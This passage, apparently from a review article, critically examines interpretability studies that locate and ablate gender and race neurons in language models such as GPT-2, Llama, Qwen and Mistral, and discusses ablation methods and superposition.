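LMS is how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to a nonsensical one, and SS is how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 67 scores 59.4, while a damaged model with an LMS of 72 and an SS of 50 (no preference) scores 72.

### Eleven neurons in GPT-2

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, found a much larger effect in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters. They averaged the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences from biographies of people in stereotypically female professions, and fed the average back into the model as if it were a word. Then they zeroed each neuron in turn and scored it by how much more this changed the probabilities of female words $\mathcal{F}$ than of male words $\mathcal{M}$:

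$$E = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} |\Delta \log p(t)| - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} |\Delta \log p(t)|$$

They did the same for male professions and male words. To test the neurons, they gave the model biographies and checked whether it rated masculine or feminine words as more likely to be the next token. The intact model was right for 95.1% of women and 98.4% of men. Zeroing one "female" neuron cut accuracy for women to 13.9%, and zeroing 11 cut it to 2.9%, while accuracy for men stayed above 96%. Zeroing 11 "male" neurons lowered accuracy for men to 5.0% and raised it for women to 99.2%.

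This is strong evidence that the neurons affect gendered output, but weaker evidence that they hold the model's information about a person's gender. Suppose the log-odds of feminine over masculine words are +2 for every woman and −4 for every man. A neuron that adds 3 to the log-odds of every biography contains no information about anyone, but removing it changes the values to −1 and −7. The model would then favor masculine words for every woman, even though the gap between the two groups is still 6. Checking whether women still have higher log-odds than men after the ablation would show whether the neurons hold information about gender or only shift every biography by the same amount.

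Kavuri and colleagues call the neurons stereotypical, but they selected them using words that include "mother", "queen", "father" and "king", which are male or female by definition. The intact model's high accuracy also suggests that most biographies revealed the person's gender, for example through a pronoun. If so, the ablation stopped the model from using a stated fact.

The same kind of ablation appears to remove bias on IndiBias, a benchmark of paired sentences about Indian society. One sentence in each pair is stereotypical and the other is not, so an unbiased model should prefer each about half the time. GPT-2 Large preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs. Zeroing 11 female neurons reduced this to 50.1%, but the ablated model also misidentified 97% of the women in the biographies.

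### Rewriting sentences in three genders

You and colleagues added a third category, neutral wording such as "they" and "firefighter". They recorded neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on thousands of sentences labelled feminine, masculine or neutral. For their activation they used the product of gate and up-projection. They then compared each gender $g$ with the other two combined ($\neg g$) on three measures. One is the difference in mean activation, in standard deviations, and another is the difference in the log-odds of a positive activation:

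$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}, \qquad \Delta_g = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_{\neg g}}{1-p_{\neg g}}$$

The third is the relative difference in means. They assigned a neuron to the gender with the highest combined score if $d_g$ was at least 0.5, $\Delta_g$ was at least 0.7 (roughly double the odds), and the neuron was active on at least 8% of tokens.

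In Qwen, 78% to 91% of the selected neurons were in the first six layers, depending on the dataset. In Llama, the share was 41% to 47%, and on the smaller dataset another 43% were in the last six layers. Every sentence in the larger dataset contains a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, so many of the early neurons may simply detect words such as "she" and "waitress".

The team then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a target gender while zeroing the neurons for the other two. When the target was feminine, this raised Qwen's share of feminine words on the larger dataset by 0.17 percentage points, or about one word in 600. The largest gain in Llama was 0.89 points. Other methods of choosing neurons caused bigger changes, but often in the wrong direction. LAPE, for example, lowered Qwen's share of feminine words by 4.0 points when the target was feminine.

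Effects this small are sensitive to the settings. On the smaller dataset, Qwen's gain in feminine words was 0.07 points, and raising the threshold for $d_g$ from 0.5 to 0.7 turned it into a loss of 0.01. The figures for the chosen thresholds match the reported test results exactly, so the team seems to have compared thresholds on the test sentences, which favours the chosen ones.

The human evaluation is more encouraging. Two annotators judged 200 outputs from each condition without knowing which was which. One found the target gender in 85.4% of the ordinary rewrites and 99.0% of those with neurons zeroed, and the other found it in 86.9% and 94.4%. With the neurons zeroed, one annotator's rating for preserved meaning rose from 98.0% to 100%, while the other's fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. This is decent evidence that the neurons affect explicit gender wording, but the task doesn't test whether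 the model still associates nurses with women.

### GKnow: the same neurons serve both

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested stereotype and fact side by side. They classified each prompt by what it gives the model (the assumption) and what the model has to produce (the prediction). Each can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word, a name, a factually gendered noun or a stereotyped term. Leaving out the cases where both are of the same type gives 20 combinations, of which eight involve a stereotype. Most of the analysis uses the eight combinations that predict a pronoun or a gender word, because the models gave the expected answer a very low probability in the others:

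| Assumption | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | | She identifies as [female] |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
| Factual noun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotyped term | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

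Veloso and Schütze first looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that can reproduce at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task without the rest of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotype also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the prompt contained a pronoun instead. Circuits for factual nouns also worked well on stereotyped terms. They conclude that stereotypical and factual gender are severely entangled.

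The method may have produced part of this overlap. It found each circuit by comparing a prompt with an altered version. For a stereotypically female subject such as "nurse", the altered version had an explicitly male word, so the comparison also picked up connections that carry factual gender. Comparing "nurse" with "guard" would have avoided this. The circuits also transferred fairly well between different kinds of prediction, so good transfer isn't unique to stereotype and fact. Circuits for gender words recovered on average 77.2% of performance on other gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks.

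The neuron experiment doesn't depend on these altered prompts. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had done for facts, to find the neurons that most raised the probability of the stereotypical gender word. They then set the activation of each of the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero or to its mean. The table gives the probabilities of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"), scaled to sum to 100.

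| Model and intervention | Stereotyped prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) | Factual prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 67.7 / 28.9 / 3.4 | 91.5 / 7.2 / 1.3 |
| 10 neurons zeroed | 63.6 / 26.4 / 10.0 | 90.1 / 7.9 / 2.0 |
| 50 neurons zeroed | 47.0 / 23.8 / 29.2 | 79.9 / 12.4 / 7.8 |
| 50 neurons at their mean | 61.5 / 31.2 / 7.3 | 88.2 / 9.7 / 2.1 |
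| Olmo-7B, intact | 63.7 / 26.6 / 9.7 | 90.1 / 8.0 / 2.0 |
| 50 neurons at their mean | 49.8 / 32.8 / 17.5 | 57.5 / 25.0 / 17.5 |

The third row shows less stereotyping but more factual errors. On stereotyped prompts, the probability of the stereotypical answer fell by 20.6 points, and the share of prompts on which Llama preferred that answer fell from 79% to 53%. On factual prompts, the probability of the correct gender fell by 11.6 points, and Llama, which had preferred the correct gender every time, now got about one in ten wrong. A benchmark made up only of stereotyped prompts would miss these errors and count the result as a success. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed nothing.

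The reduction in stereotyping is also smaller than it looks. On stereotyped prompts, the ablation made both genders less likely, and the neutral word gained all the probability they lost. The ratio of the expected gender's probability to the opposite gender's fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. On factual prompts, it fell from 12.8 to 6.5. In a choice between "he" and "she", the ablation therefore weakened the stereotype only slightly but roughly halved the odds in favour of the correct word.

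Veloso and Schütze also zeroed the top 50 neurons that appeared only in the stereotypical set. This didn't change the model's preferred answer on any group of prompts, which fits their view that the influential neurons serve both kinds of gender. But excluding the shared neurons also excludes many of the highest-scoring ones, so these 50 would probably have had less effect anyway. A fairer test would compare them with shared neurons that have similar scores.

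### Why zero is not neutral

Setting a neuron to zero can make later layers behave strangely even if the neuron carried no useful information, because those layers developed during training alongside the values it normally takes. If its activation is usually between 2 and 4, later layers usually receive at least twice its output vector. Zeroing the neuron removes that constant contribution and can give them an input unlike anything in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components.

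In a study of how models judge true and false statements, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the attribute, on which a neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing $a$ with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

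A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts by setting the activation to the midpoint, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other prompt. The dose from zeroing can vary widely, as in two examples from Yu and Ananiadou. For the attention neuron with activations of 0.38 and −0.41, zero is very close to the midpoint, so the dose is about 0. For the MLP neuron with activations of −0.03 for the guard and 1.09 for the nurse, the dose is −0.95 on the nurse prompt and +0.95 on the guard prompt. Zeroing this neuron therefore gives it nearly its guard value on the nurse prompt and hardly changes it on the guard prompt.

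If a neuron that promotes "she" had activations of 4 for "sister" and 2 for "brother", the dose would be −3 for "sister" and +3 for "brother". Later layers would then receive a stronger male signal from both prompts than from any ordinary sentence about a man. This could explain why GPT-2 Large called nearly everyone male after losing its female neurons.

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of texts, rather than with zero. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes information that varies across those texts and keeps what is constant. In Llama, it had a much milder effect than zeroing, lowering the probability of the expected answer by 6.1 points on stereotyped prompts and 3.3 on factual ones. But the ratio of expected to opposite gender on stereotyped prompts was 2.0 after both methods. The main difference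 on these prompts was that zeroing made the neutral word far more likely.

One explanation is that the 50 neurons carry both a constant signal that a gendered word should come next and a varying signal for which gender it should be. Mean ablation would keep the constant signal, while zeroing would remove both. A smaller experiment on Olmo fits this explanation. Over a set of stereotyped prompts, zeroing Olmo's top five neurons reduced the total number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words from 308 to 130. One of Olmo's neurons that matters for several pronoun tasks promotes "they", "he" and "she" together, so "pronoun neuron" would be a better name for it.

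Mean ablation isn't always milder than zeroing, and it doesn't protect factual gender. In Olmo, it lowered the expected answer by 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and by 32.5 on factual ones. The mean can also be a value the neuron rarely or never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 95% of tokens and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.5. This may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing less harmful than mean ablation in image networks. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead.

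A third option is to copy in the activation from a real prompt about the other gender. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this and related methods on several tasks, including gender. At most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on later activity outside its normal range. This is reassuring about swapping activations between prompts, but it doesn't show that zeroing them is safe.

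Ablating a neuron may not show its full importance, even with a well-chosen replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues found that 52 of the 81 later components they examined counteracted the main truth-judging neurons in the intact model. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition, which hid part of the loss. If later components oppose gender neurons in a similar way, ablation will understate how much the gender neurons contribute.

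### Where the studies disagree

Yu and Ananiadou report a successful edit, and Veloso and Schütze call ablation an unreliable way to remove bias, but their measurements are compatible. Reading, science and arithmetic questions rarely depend on knowing that a sister is female, so a model could answer them well and still have lost its knowledge of factual gender. Testing a model on GKnow after editing the filtered selection of 50 neurons would show whether the edit preserves that knowledge.

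The findings about layers are also compatible, because the studies selected neurons differently. You et al. selected neurons that respond to gendered sentences, and found many near the input. The other teams selected neurons for their effect on the output, and the examples they give are mostly in the middle and late layers. A model could detect "waitress" early and use other neurons to produce "she" later.

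The size of the effect is harder to compare. One neuron was enough to reverse most answers about women in GPT-2 Large, while ten lowered factual accuracy in Llama by only about a point. The models differ in size. Kavuri and colleagues also report results for men and women separately, whereas Veloso and Schütze average over both, so a push towards one gender could partly cancel out in their averages.

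The studies disagree about what a balanced bias score means. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that removing the neurons they identified neutralises the stereotype. Veloso and Schütze's results suggest that weakening both stereotypical and factual gender associations can produce such a score, and the biographies in *NEAT* itself support this reading.

It is still unclear whether any edit can separate stereotypes from factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited directions that combine many neurons and tried to protect the directions most associated with factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the influence of stereotypes by 47% and that of factual gender by 37%. Without the protection, the reductions were 68% and 53%, so the protection mostly reduced how much of both was removed. It worked somewhat better in Llama 2 13B, where the reductions were 51% and 36% with protection, and 60%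 and 51% without it. In that model, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions and stereotypes were spread over hundreds, but the two still overlapped.

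## Race, ethnicity and other demographic attributes

English pronouns mark gender but not race, so researchers who want a model to respond to a person's race must convey it another way. They use three kinds of input and call all of them demographic. An explicit label names the group ("a Black patient"). A proxy cue suggests the group through a surname, a dialect or a note that the patient needs a Russian interpreter. A persona is a role that the prompt asks the model to take on ("how would a Black woman rate this comment?").

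These inputs may activate different neurons. In the model's later layers, a neuron that promotes "White" could fire after the label, and one that promotes "Moscow" could fire after the note about the interpreter. A persona might affect neither of them and instead affect the neurons that help choose a rating.

### One group, several cues

Models' answers suggest that different cues to a user's race aren't interchangeable. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the user's race should make no difference. They signalled race with a name ("User name is Tyrone"), a dialect, an earlier conversation or a label ("User is a Black male"), and measured how far each cue shifted the answers from those given without a cue. The shifts correlated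 at about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for users of the same race, compared with about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference between Black and White users depended on the cue.

The shifts for Black and White users probably look alike partly because of the format of the cues. Names and labels both appeared as a note in the model's memory, and a note about anything might shift the answers, regardless of how the model represents race. Testing a note about the user's favourite colour would show how much of the shift is unrelated to race.

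Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven models and described the cues as highly correlated, which seems to contradict Tonneau and colleagues. But they correlated the models' answers, not the shifts from a baseline. An answer depends mostly on the question, so answers under two cues can correlate highly even if the cues shift them differently. Both teams found that the choice of cue changed which group differences appeared, which is the point that matters for bias research.

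There is good evidence that language models represent demographic labels and their proxies similarly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. They then applied the race probe to users who gave only a surname. In Magistral 24B, the probe distinguished surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels and surnames therefore move the residual stream in a similar direction. Different neurons could still respond to each, because many neurons can write in the same direction.

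*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that, for some groups, models keep inferring a user's identity from stereotypical cues even after the user has stated a different one.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for race neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using two datasets. From the first, ToxiGen, they used machine-generated toxic statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The second, C-REACT, contains 17,281 sentences from clinical notes. Some state the patient's race ("Pt is 42 yo AA female"), and others only imply it ("Pt required a Spanish interpreter"). C-REACT had enough cases only for White, Black and Asian patients.

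Most of the methods described so far begin with a neuron's activity or its effect on the answer. Hu and colleagues began with its output vector. They trained a probe to predict the group from the final layer's residual stream, which gave them a direction $d_c$ for each group $c$. Then they scored every neuron $n$ in the last four layers by how closely its output vector points in that direction:

$$s_n(c) = \frac{d_c \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}}{\lVert d_c \rVert \, \lVert w_n^{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

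They took the top 20 neurons, used the logit lens to list the words each one promotes, and kept only those whose words clearly fitted the group. On ToxiGen, this left a total of eight neurons in Llama across all four groups.

The procedure finds neurons that help the model name a group. It can't find neurons in earlier layers, or late-layer neurons that change how the model treats a group without promoting its name. Given the final filter, it is also unsurprising that the remaining neurons are associated with interpretable words. The probe directions were less interpretable. In Qwen, the 20 words closest to the direction for Black people were mostly code fragments and unrelated words, although the probe classified about 75% of all statements correctly.

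Some of the selected neurons seem to be tied to word forms as much as to demographic groups. One of Llama's Native American neurons promotes "colonial", "Colonel" and "Colin". A Qwen neuron for Asian patients mostly promotes words for "habit", probably because the Chinese word for habit begins with the same character as Xi Jinping's surname. One of Llama's neurons for Black patients promotes "blacklist" and "Blackburn", and the selection method would pick up a neuron for the colour word or its letters.

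Hu and colleagues then checked whether the neurons respond to texts about the group each is tied to, and found only a partial match. They define activation as the product of the gate and the up-projection, so a negative value means that the neuron subtracts its output vector. Neurons for Latino people responded most clearly to texts about their group, with an average activation of 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen. Neurons for Black people responded positively in Llama and Mistral but more weakly in Qwen. Neurons for Asian and Native American people responded weakly, and in several models their average activation on texts about their own group was negative.

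The evidence for the Latino result is weaker than it looks, because Llama had only one Latino neuron and Qwen had three. A neuron in a late layer that promotes "Mexican" may also fire because the model is likely to predict that word next, as it often will in statements about Mexicans.

### Label neurons and proxy neurons

For the clinical notes, Hu and colleagues trained one probe on sentences that state the patient's race and another on sentences that only imply it. The probes led to partly different neurons. These are examples from Llama:

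| Group | Words promoted by label neurons | Words promoted by proxy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| White | White, white | Russian, Moscow; Czech, Hungarian |
| Asian | Chinese, Beijing; Asia | Chinese, Beijing; Indian, Mumbai |
| Black | African; black; Jamaica, Haiti | African; Congo, Caribbean |

Label and proxy neurons differ most clearly for White patients. In Mistral, none of the four proxy neurons for White patients is also a label neuron. For Black patients, all the proxy neurons (two in Qwen and one in Mistral) are also label neurons in the same model. For Asian patients, three of Qwen's seven proxy neurons are also label neurons.

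The White proxy neurons concern Russia because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in the notes. The probe therefore learned that "Russian" predicts "White". Notes from a hospital with many Italian speakers would probably have led to different neurons. "Russian neurons" would be a more accurate name, because they indicate White patients only in data like these.

### Correcting misclassified patients

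Hu and colleagues next tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They showed each model a sentence containing only a proxy cue and asked it to choose the patient's race from White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The other models made far fewer errors. Qwen's most common error was also to classify White patients as Asian (27 cases), while Mistral's was to classify them as Black (16 cases).

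The team then replaced the activation $a$ of each neuron for the wrongly chosen group with

$$a' = -k\,|a|$$

where $k$ is 5, 10 or 20. They call this sign-flipping, but it makes every activation strongly negative, including those that were already negative. The table shows results for the label neurons at $k = 5$, along with their average activation before the change.

| Model | Targeted error | Cases | Activation on these errors | Activation on White patients classified correctly | Errors corrected |
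|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | White as Asian | 395 | −0.59 | −0.53 | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | White as Asian | 27 | +5.85 | +6.04 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White as Black | 16 | +0.89 | +0.82 | 75% |

The original wrong answer disappeared completely in all three models. Changing the proxy neurons corrected fewer errors and left some wrong answers in place. Hu and colleagues conclude that label neurons have a stronger causal influence on the prediction.

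The activations make it doubtful that these neurons caused the errors. In every model, the neurons were about as active when the model classified a White patient correctly as when it made the mistake. In Llama, the Asian label neurons were already negative on average when the model answered "Asian", so they were pushing it away from that answer. The intervention made that push five times as strong, which shows that a large enough push against a word can stop the model from choosing it.

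Having only three options also makes correction easy. Once a model can no longer answer "Asian" for a patient who speaks Russian, it has to choose between White and Black, and White is the obvious choice. A simple control would be to block the word "Asian" in the output without changing any neurons. If that also corrected 80% of Llama's errors, the neurons would not be needed to explain the result. In Mistral, larger values of $k$ increasingly moved the answers from Black to Asian instead of White, as one might expect if the method mainly removes one option.

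These correction rates cover only cases that the models originally got wrong. If Llama can't answer "Asian", it will presumably also misclassify the Asian patients it had classified correctly, so its overall accuracy could rise or fall. The prompt also lists Asian last, so some of Llama's errors may come from a preference for the last option. Reordering the options would test this.

The results for the other two models are imprecise. Mistral's 75% is 12 cases out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 90%. Hu and colleagues did not compare the selected neurons with random ones. At $k = 20$, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable, a sign of general damage.

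Hu and colleagues also conclude that models distribute race over many units. This may be right, but a search that keeps at most 20 neurons per group in four layers is weak evidence. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Without intervention, 98% of the model's sarcoidosis patients were female. All of them were male after the researchers took the MLP output for "Male" in "The patient is Male", at least doubled it, and copied it into the last token of the disease name in layer 18.

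When Ahsan and colleagues copied the whole MLP output for "prostate" into sentences about stereotypically female professions, the model switched from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences. The proxy "prostate" therefore had the same effect on gender as the label "male" when the whole output was copied.

Copying activations in one layer changed a patient's race less reliably than gender. An early layer and several middle layers all had some influence on race, and copying activations in several neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that race is spread across more layers than gender. The number of options may also contribute to the difference, since a push away from "female" almost always produces "male", while a push away from "Asian" can produce any of several other races.

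### Neurons that appear with a persona

Researchers use a persona to have a model predict what members of a group would think. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested such predictions with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used human ratings of toxicity, sentiment, politeness and offensiveness, and reports of emotions, all with demographic details about the people who gave them. They asked the models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and tried every combination of the available attributes. They measured agreement with the human ratings by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), and by accuracy for emotions.

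Personas helped most on toxicity. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without a persona to 0.323 when the prompt included the person's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Personas with one to three attributes usually worked best, and those with all the attributes never did.

To see what a persona changes inside the model, Kamruzzaman and colleagues adapted the method that Ying and colleagues had used for languages. They took the ten most active neurons in each layer with the persona and calculated the share across all layers, $p$, that were not among their layer's ten most active without the persona. On toxicity, $p$ was between 0.36 and 0.49 in four of the models, and between 0.70 and 0.80 in DeepSeek-R1-7B.

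Changing almost any words in a prompt will replace some of the most active neurons, so the measure has no natural zero point. Kamruzzaman and colleagues used three paraphrases of each prompt, so they could have measured how many neurons change between two versions without a persona as a baseline. An irrelevant persona, such as a person who owns a bicycle, would be an even better comparison. A high $p$ may also just mean that the model gave a different answer, as in Ying and colleagues' experiment.

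The researchers expected attributes that bring in more new neurons to improve agreement with human raters. They correlated $p$ with agreement across the attributes for each of the 25 combinations of model and task. Six correlations were statistically significant, two of them positive (Llama and Qwen on toxicity) and four negative. The strongest was −0.98, for Gemma on emotions. Each correlation was calculated from only five to nine attributes.

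For Llama on toxicity, the correlation was 0.74, but seven of the eight attributes lowered agreement below the level without a persona. Attributes with more new neurons tended to lower it less, so even a positive correlation doesn't mean that the new neurons helped. This correlation also depends largely on race and LGBTQ status, and would be about 0.28 without them.

DeepSeek had the most new neurons on every task, but no single attribute improved its agreement on any task. Kamruzzaman and colleagues call this a "high-volume paradox" and suggest that the persona disturbs the model broadly without engaging relevant knowledge. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the recorded activity includes that reasoning, two responses will share fewer words than two bare ratings would, and so fewer of the most active neurons.

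They explain the mix of positive and negative correlations by "directional coherence", meaning how far an attribute's subgroups agree about which words signal toxicity or offence. They argue that new neurons should help when the subgroups agree. But the importance of religion gave Qwen its second-largest gain on toxicity despite a coherence of almost exactly zero. The reasoning is also questionable. A prompt about a woman has to match only women's ratings, so it doesn't matter if men's ratings differ. Specifying the person's gender would add nothing if the two groups agreed completely.

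The researchers masked the ten most active neurons per layer in Llama, which lowered agreement with raters but hardly affected performance on science questions. This test helped them settle on ten as the number of neurons. They did not separately mask the neurons that appear only with a persona, and they describe their neuron results as correlational.

### Readable, faithful and used

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, distinguishes three easily confused properties of a model's information about groups. The information is readable if a probe can extract it from the activations, faithful if the groups differ inside the model as they do in the world, and used if the model's answers depend on it.

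Hu and colleagues' probes show that race can be read from a model's activations. Their intervention shows that a large artificial change to certain neurons alters the model's answers, but this doesn't establish that the model normally uses those neurons. Testing faithfulness requires outside data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the gender that models inferred from a user's occupation with US employment figures. In the three larger models, inferred gender correlated with the actual share of women at 0.79 to 0.87.

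Robbani did something similar for opinions, mainly in Mistral-7B, with attention heads as the main unit instead of neurons. The outside data came from Pew surveys of Americans. Each group combined two attributes, such as age 18–29 and Democrat, and there were 169 groups of six types. For every pair of groups $i$ and $j$ of the same type, Robbani calculated how much their survey answers differ:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{ij}} \mathrm{WD}\big(p_i^{(q)}, p_j^{(q)}\big)$$

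Here $Q_{ij}$ is the set of questions that both groups answered, and $p_i^{(q)}$ is the distribution of group $i$'s answers to question $q$. WD, the Wasserstein distance, measures how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Robbani then gave the model a description of each group, measured the distance between the resulting activations for every pair of groups, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that descriptions of groups with similar opinions tend to produce similar activations.

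Picking the best of 1,024 heads would produce correlations of up to about 0.34 to 0.46 by chance. Robbani therefore chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another. The table's second column gives the results. The third shows how far the model's answers moved when Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, as a percentage of the model's prediction error. The last gives the p-value for a test of whether copying the activations of all 32 heads in layer 11 from a prompt about another group moved the answers towards that group's real ones.

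| Attributes | Match with survey differences | Movement after identity swap | p-value for copying layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

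The match is good for age, education and income, and weakest for race and religion. Head 16 in layer 11 reflected survey differences in all six types. Some of the match comes from the wording of the prompts, because groups with similar descriptions often have similar opinions. After Robbani controlled for this, the head's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.59 in five types, but only 0.23 and not statistically significant for race and religion. A different head in Qwen3-8B-Base showed much the same pattern.

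The answers depended little on who the prompt described. Swapping the whole identity changed predictions by less than 2% of their error in the main experiment, and by an average of 3.2% on the larger set of questions in the table. The predictions of an instruction-tuned version of Mistral changed by 3.9%.

These percentages slightly understate how much the model's answers depend on identity. If two groups differ by 0.05 on a question and the model's prediction is off by 0.37 for both, changing its answer by the full difference between the groups would still be a change of only 14% of its error. Comparing the change with the real difference is more informative. In the one example Robbani gives, two age groups differed by 11 points and the model's answers for them differed by 1.7, or about 15% of the real gap.

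How closely an arrangement matched the surveys also didn't predict whether the model used it. Only the race-and-ideology type passed a strict test for the effect of copying layer 11, although its match with the surveys is among the weakest. The education-and-income type has one of the best matches but showed no clear effect. Copying head 16 alone never moved answers reliably in the right direction, and for race and religion it consistently moved them away from the other group's real answers. Robbani tested one model, changed one layer at a time in nearly all the tests, and had only six types to compare, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate link between how well an arrangement matches the surveys and whether the model uses it.

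The faithful arrangement also weakens when the prompt includes a survey question. Robbani first measured it with prompts that contained only the identity. Adding a survey question lowered head 16's correlation in five of the six types, and for education and income it dropped from 0.67 to 0.10. Little of the arrangement remains when the model has to answer, so the model may not be failing to use it.

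A probe on head 16 mostly captured how Americans in general answer a question, rather than how groups differ. It predicted groups' answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the model's own answers did, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. For age and party, the average error was 0.133 for this average, 0.211 for the probe and 0.300 for the model. The probe also barely recovered which groups agreed more with a given statement. Its rank correlation with the real order was between −0.05 and 0.07, when survey noise would have allowed at least 0.81.

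## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

Most of the methods so far score units one at a time and change the highest-scoring ones. This works only if the model concentrates an attribute in some of its units. If it spreads culture or race thinly over thousands of neurons, each neuron can look uninformative even though together they represent the attribute well.

### More features than neurons

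The main reason to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The argument assumes that a model represents far more features of text than it has neurons. The model can't give each feature its own neuron, so it represents features as directions, meaning patterns of activation across many neurons. A score for a single neuron can therefore miss a feature or mix it with others.

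Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and discarding negative results. If only B is present, the dot products for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the model recovers B exactly. If all three are present, they cancel and the model recovers none of them. The scheme therefore depends on few features being present at once. No single neuron represents B, and zeroing the first neuron erases A but also lowers the read-outs of B and C by a quarter.

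Larger layers can represent many more features with little interference. Two random directions across the 14,336 neurons in one MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.008 in magnitude, where 0 means a right angle. Even with 100 other features present, the interference with any one feature would be about 0.08, compared with a signal of 1.

If a model has more features than neurons, some features must share neurons, but others can still have their own. The two-neuron model could have stored A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (0, −1). The first neuron would then be a perfect detector for A, and the sign of the second would distinguish B from C. Experiments are needed to tell whether French or Iranian culture has its own neuron in a model, like A here, or shares neurons, like B in the first arrangement.

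### Four hundred weak neurons

A neuron-by-neuron search can completely miss an attribute that is spread across many neurons. Suppose texts about one culture shift 400 independent neurons by 0.1 standard deviations each. If a neuron's activation is otherwise normally distributed around zero, its probability of firing rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. Its ConAct score is 0.04, and its entropy across the two groups of texts is 0.692, just below the maximum of 0.693. Ranking neurons by either score would select none of these if enough others have clearer preferences to fill the quota.

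Adding up all 400 activations gives a very different result. The shifts add up to 40, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of neurons:

$$d = \frac{400 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{400}} = 2$$

The two groups are now two standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 84% of texts correctly. A cut-off on a single neuron would classify 52% correctly.

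The example depends heavily on the neurons being independent. With a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair, the separation falls from 2 to 0.9 and accuracy falls to 67%. The researcher also has to learn which neurons to add up. Weights estimated from 100 texts per group would give about 72% accuracy, because the error in each neuron's estimated shift would be larger than the shift itself. This matters for culture, where labelled texts are scarce.

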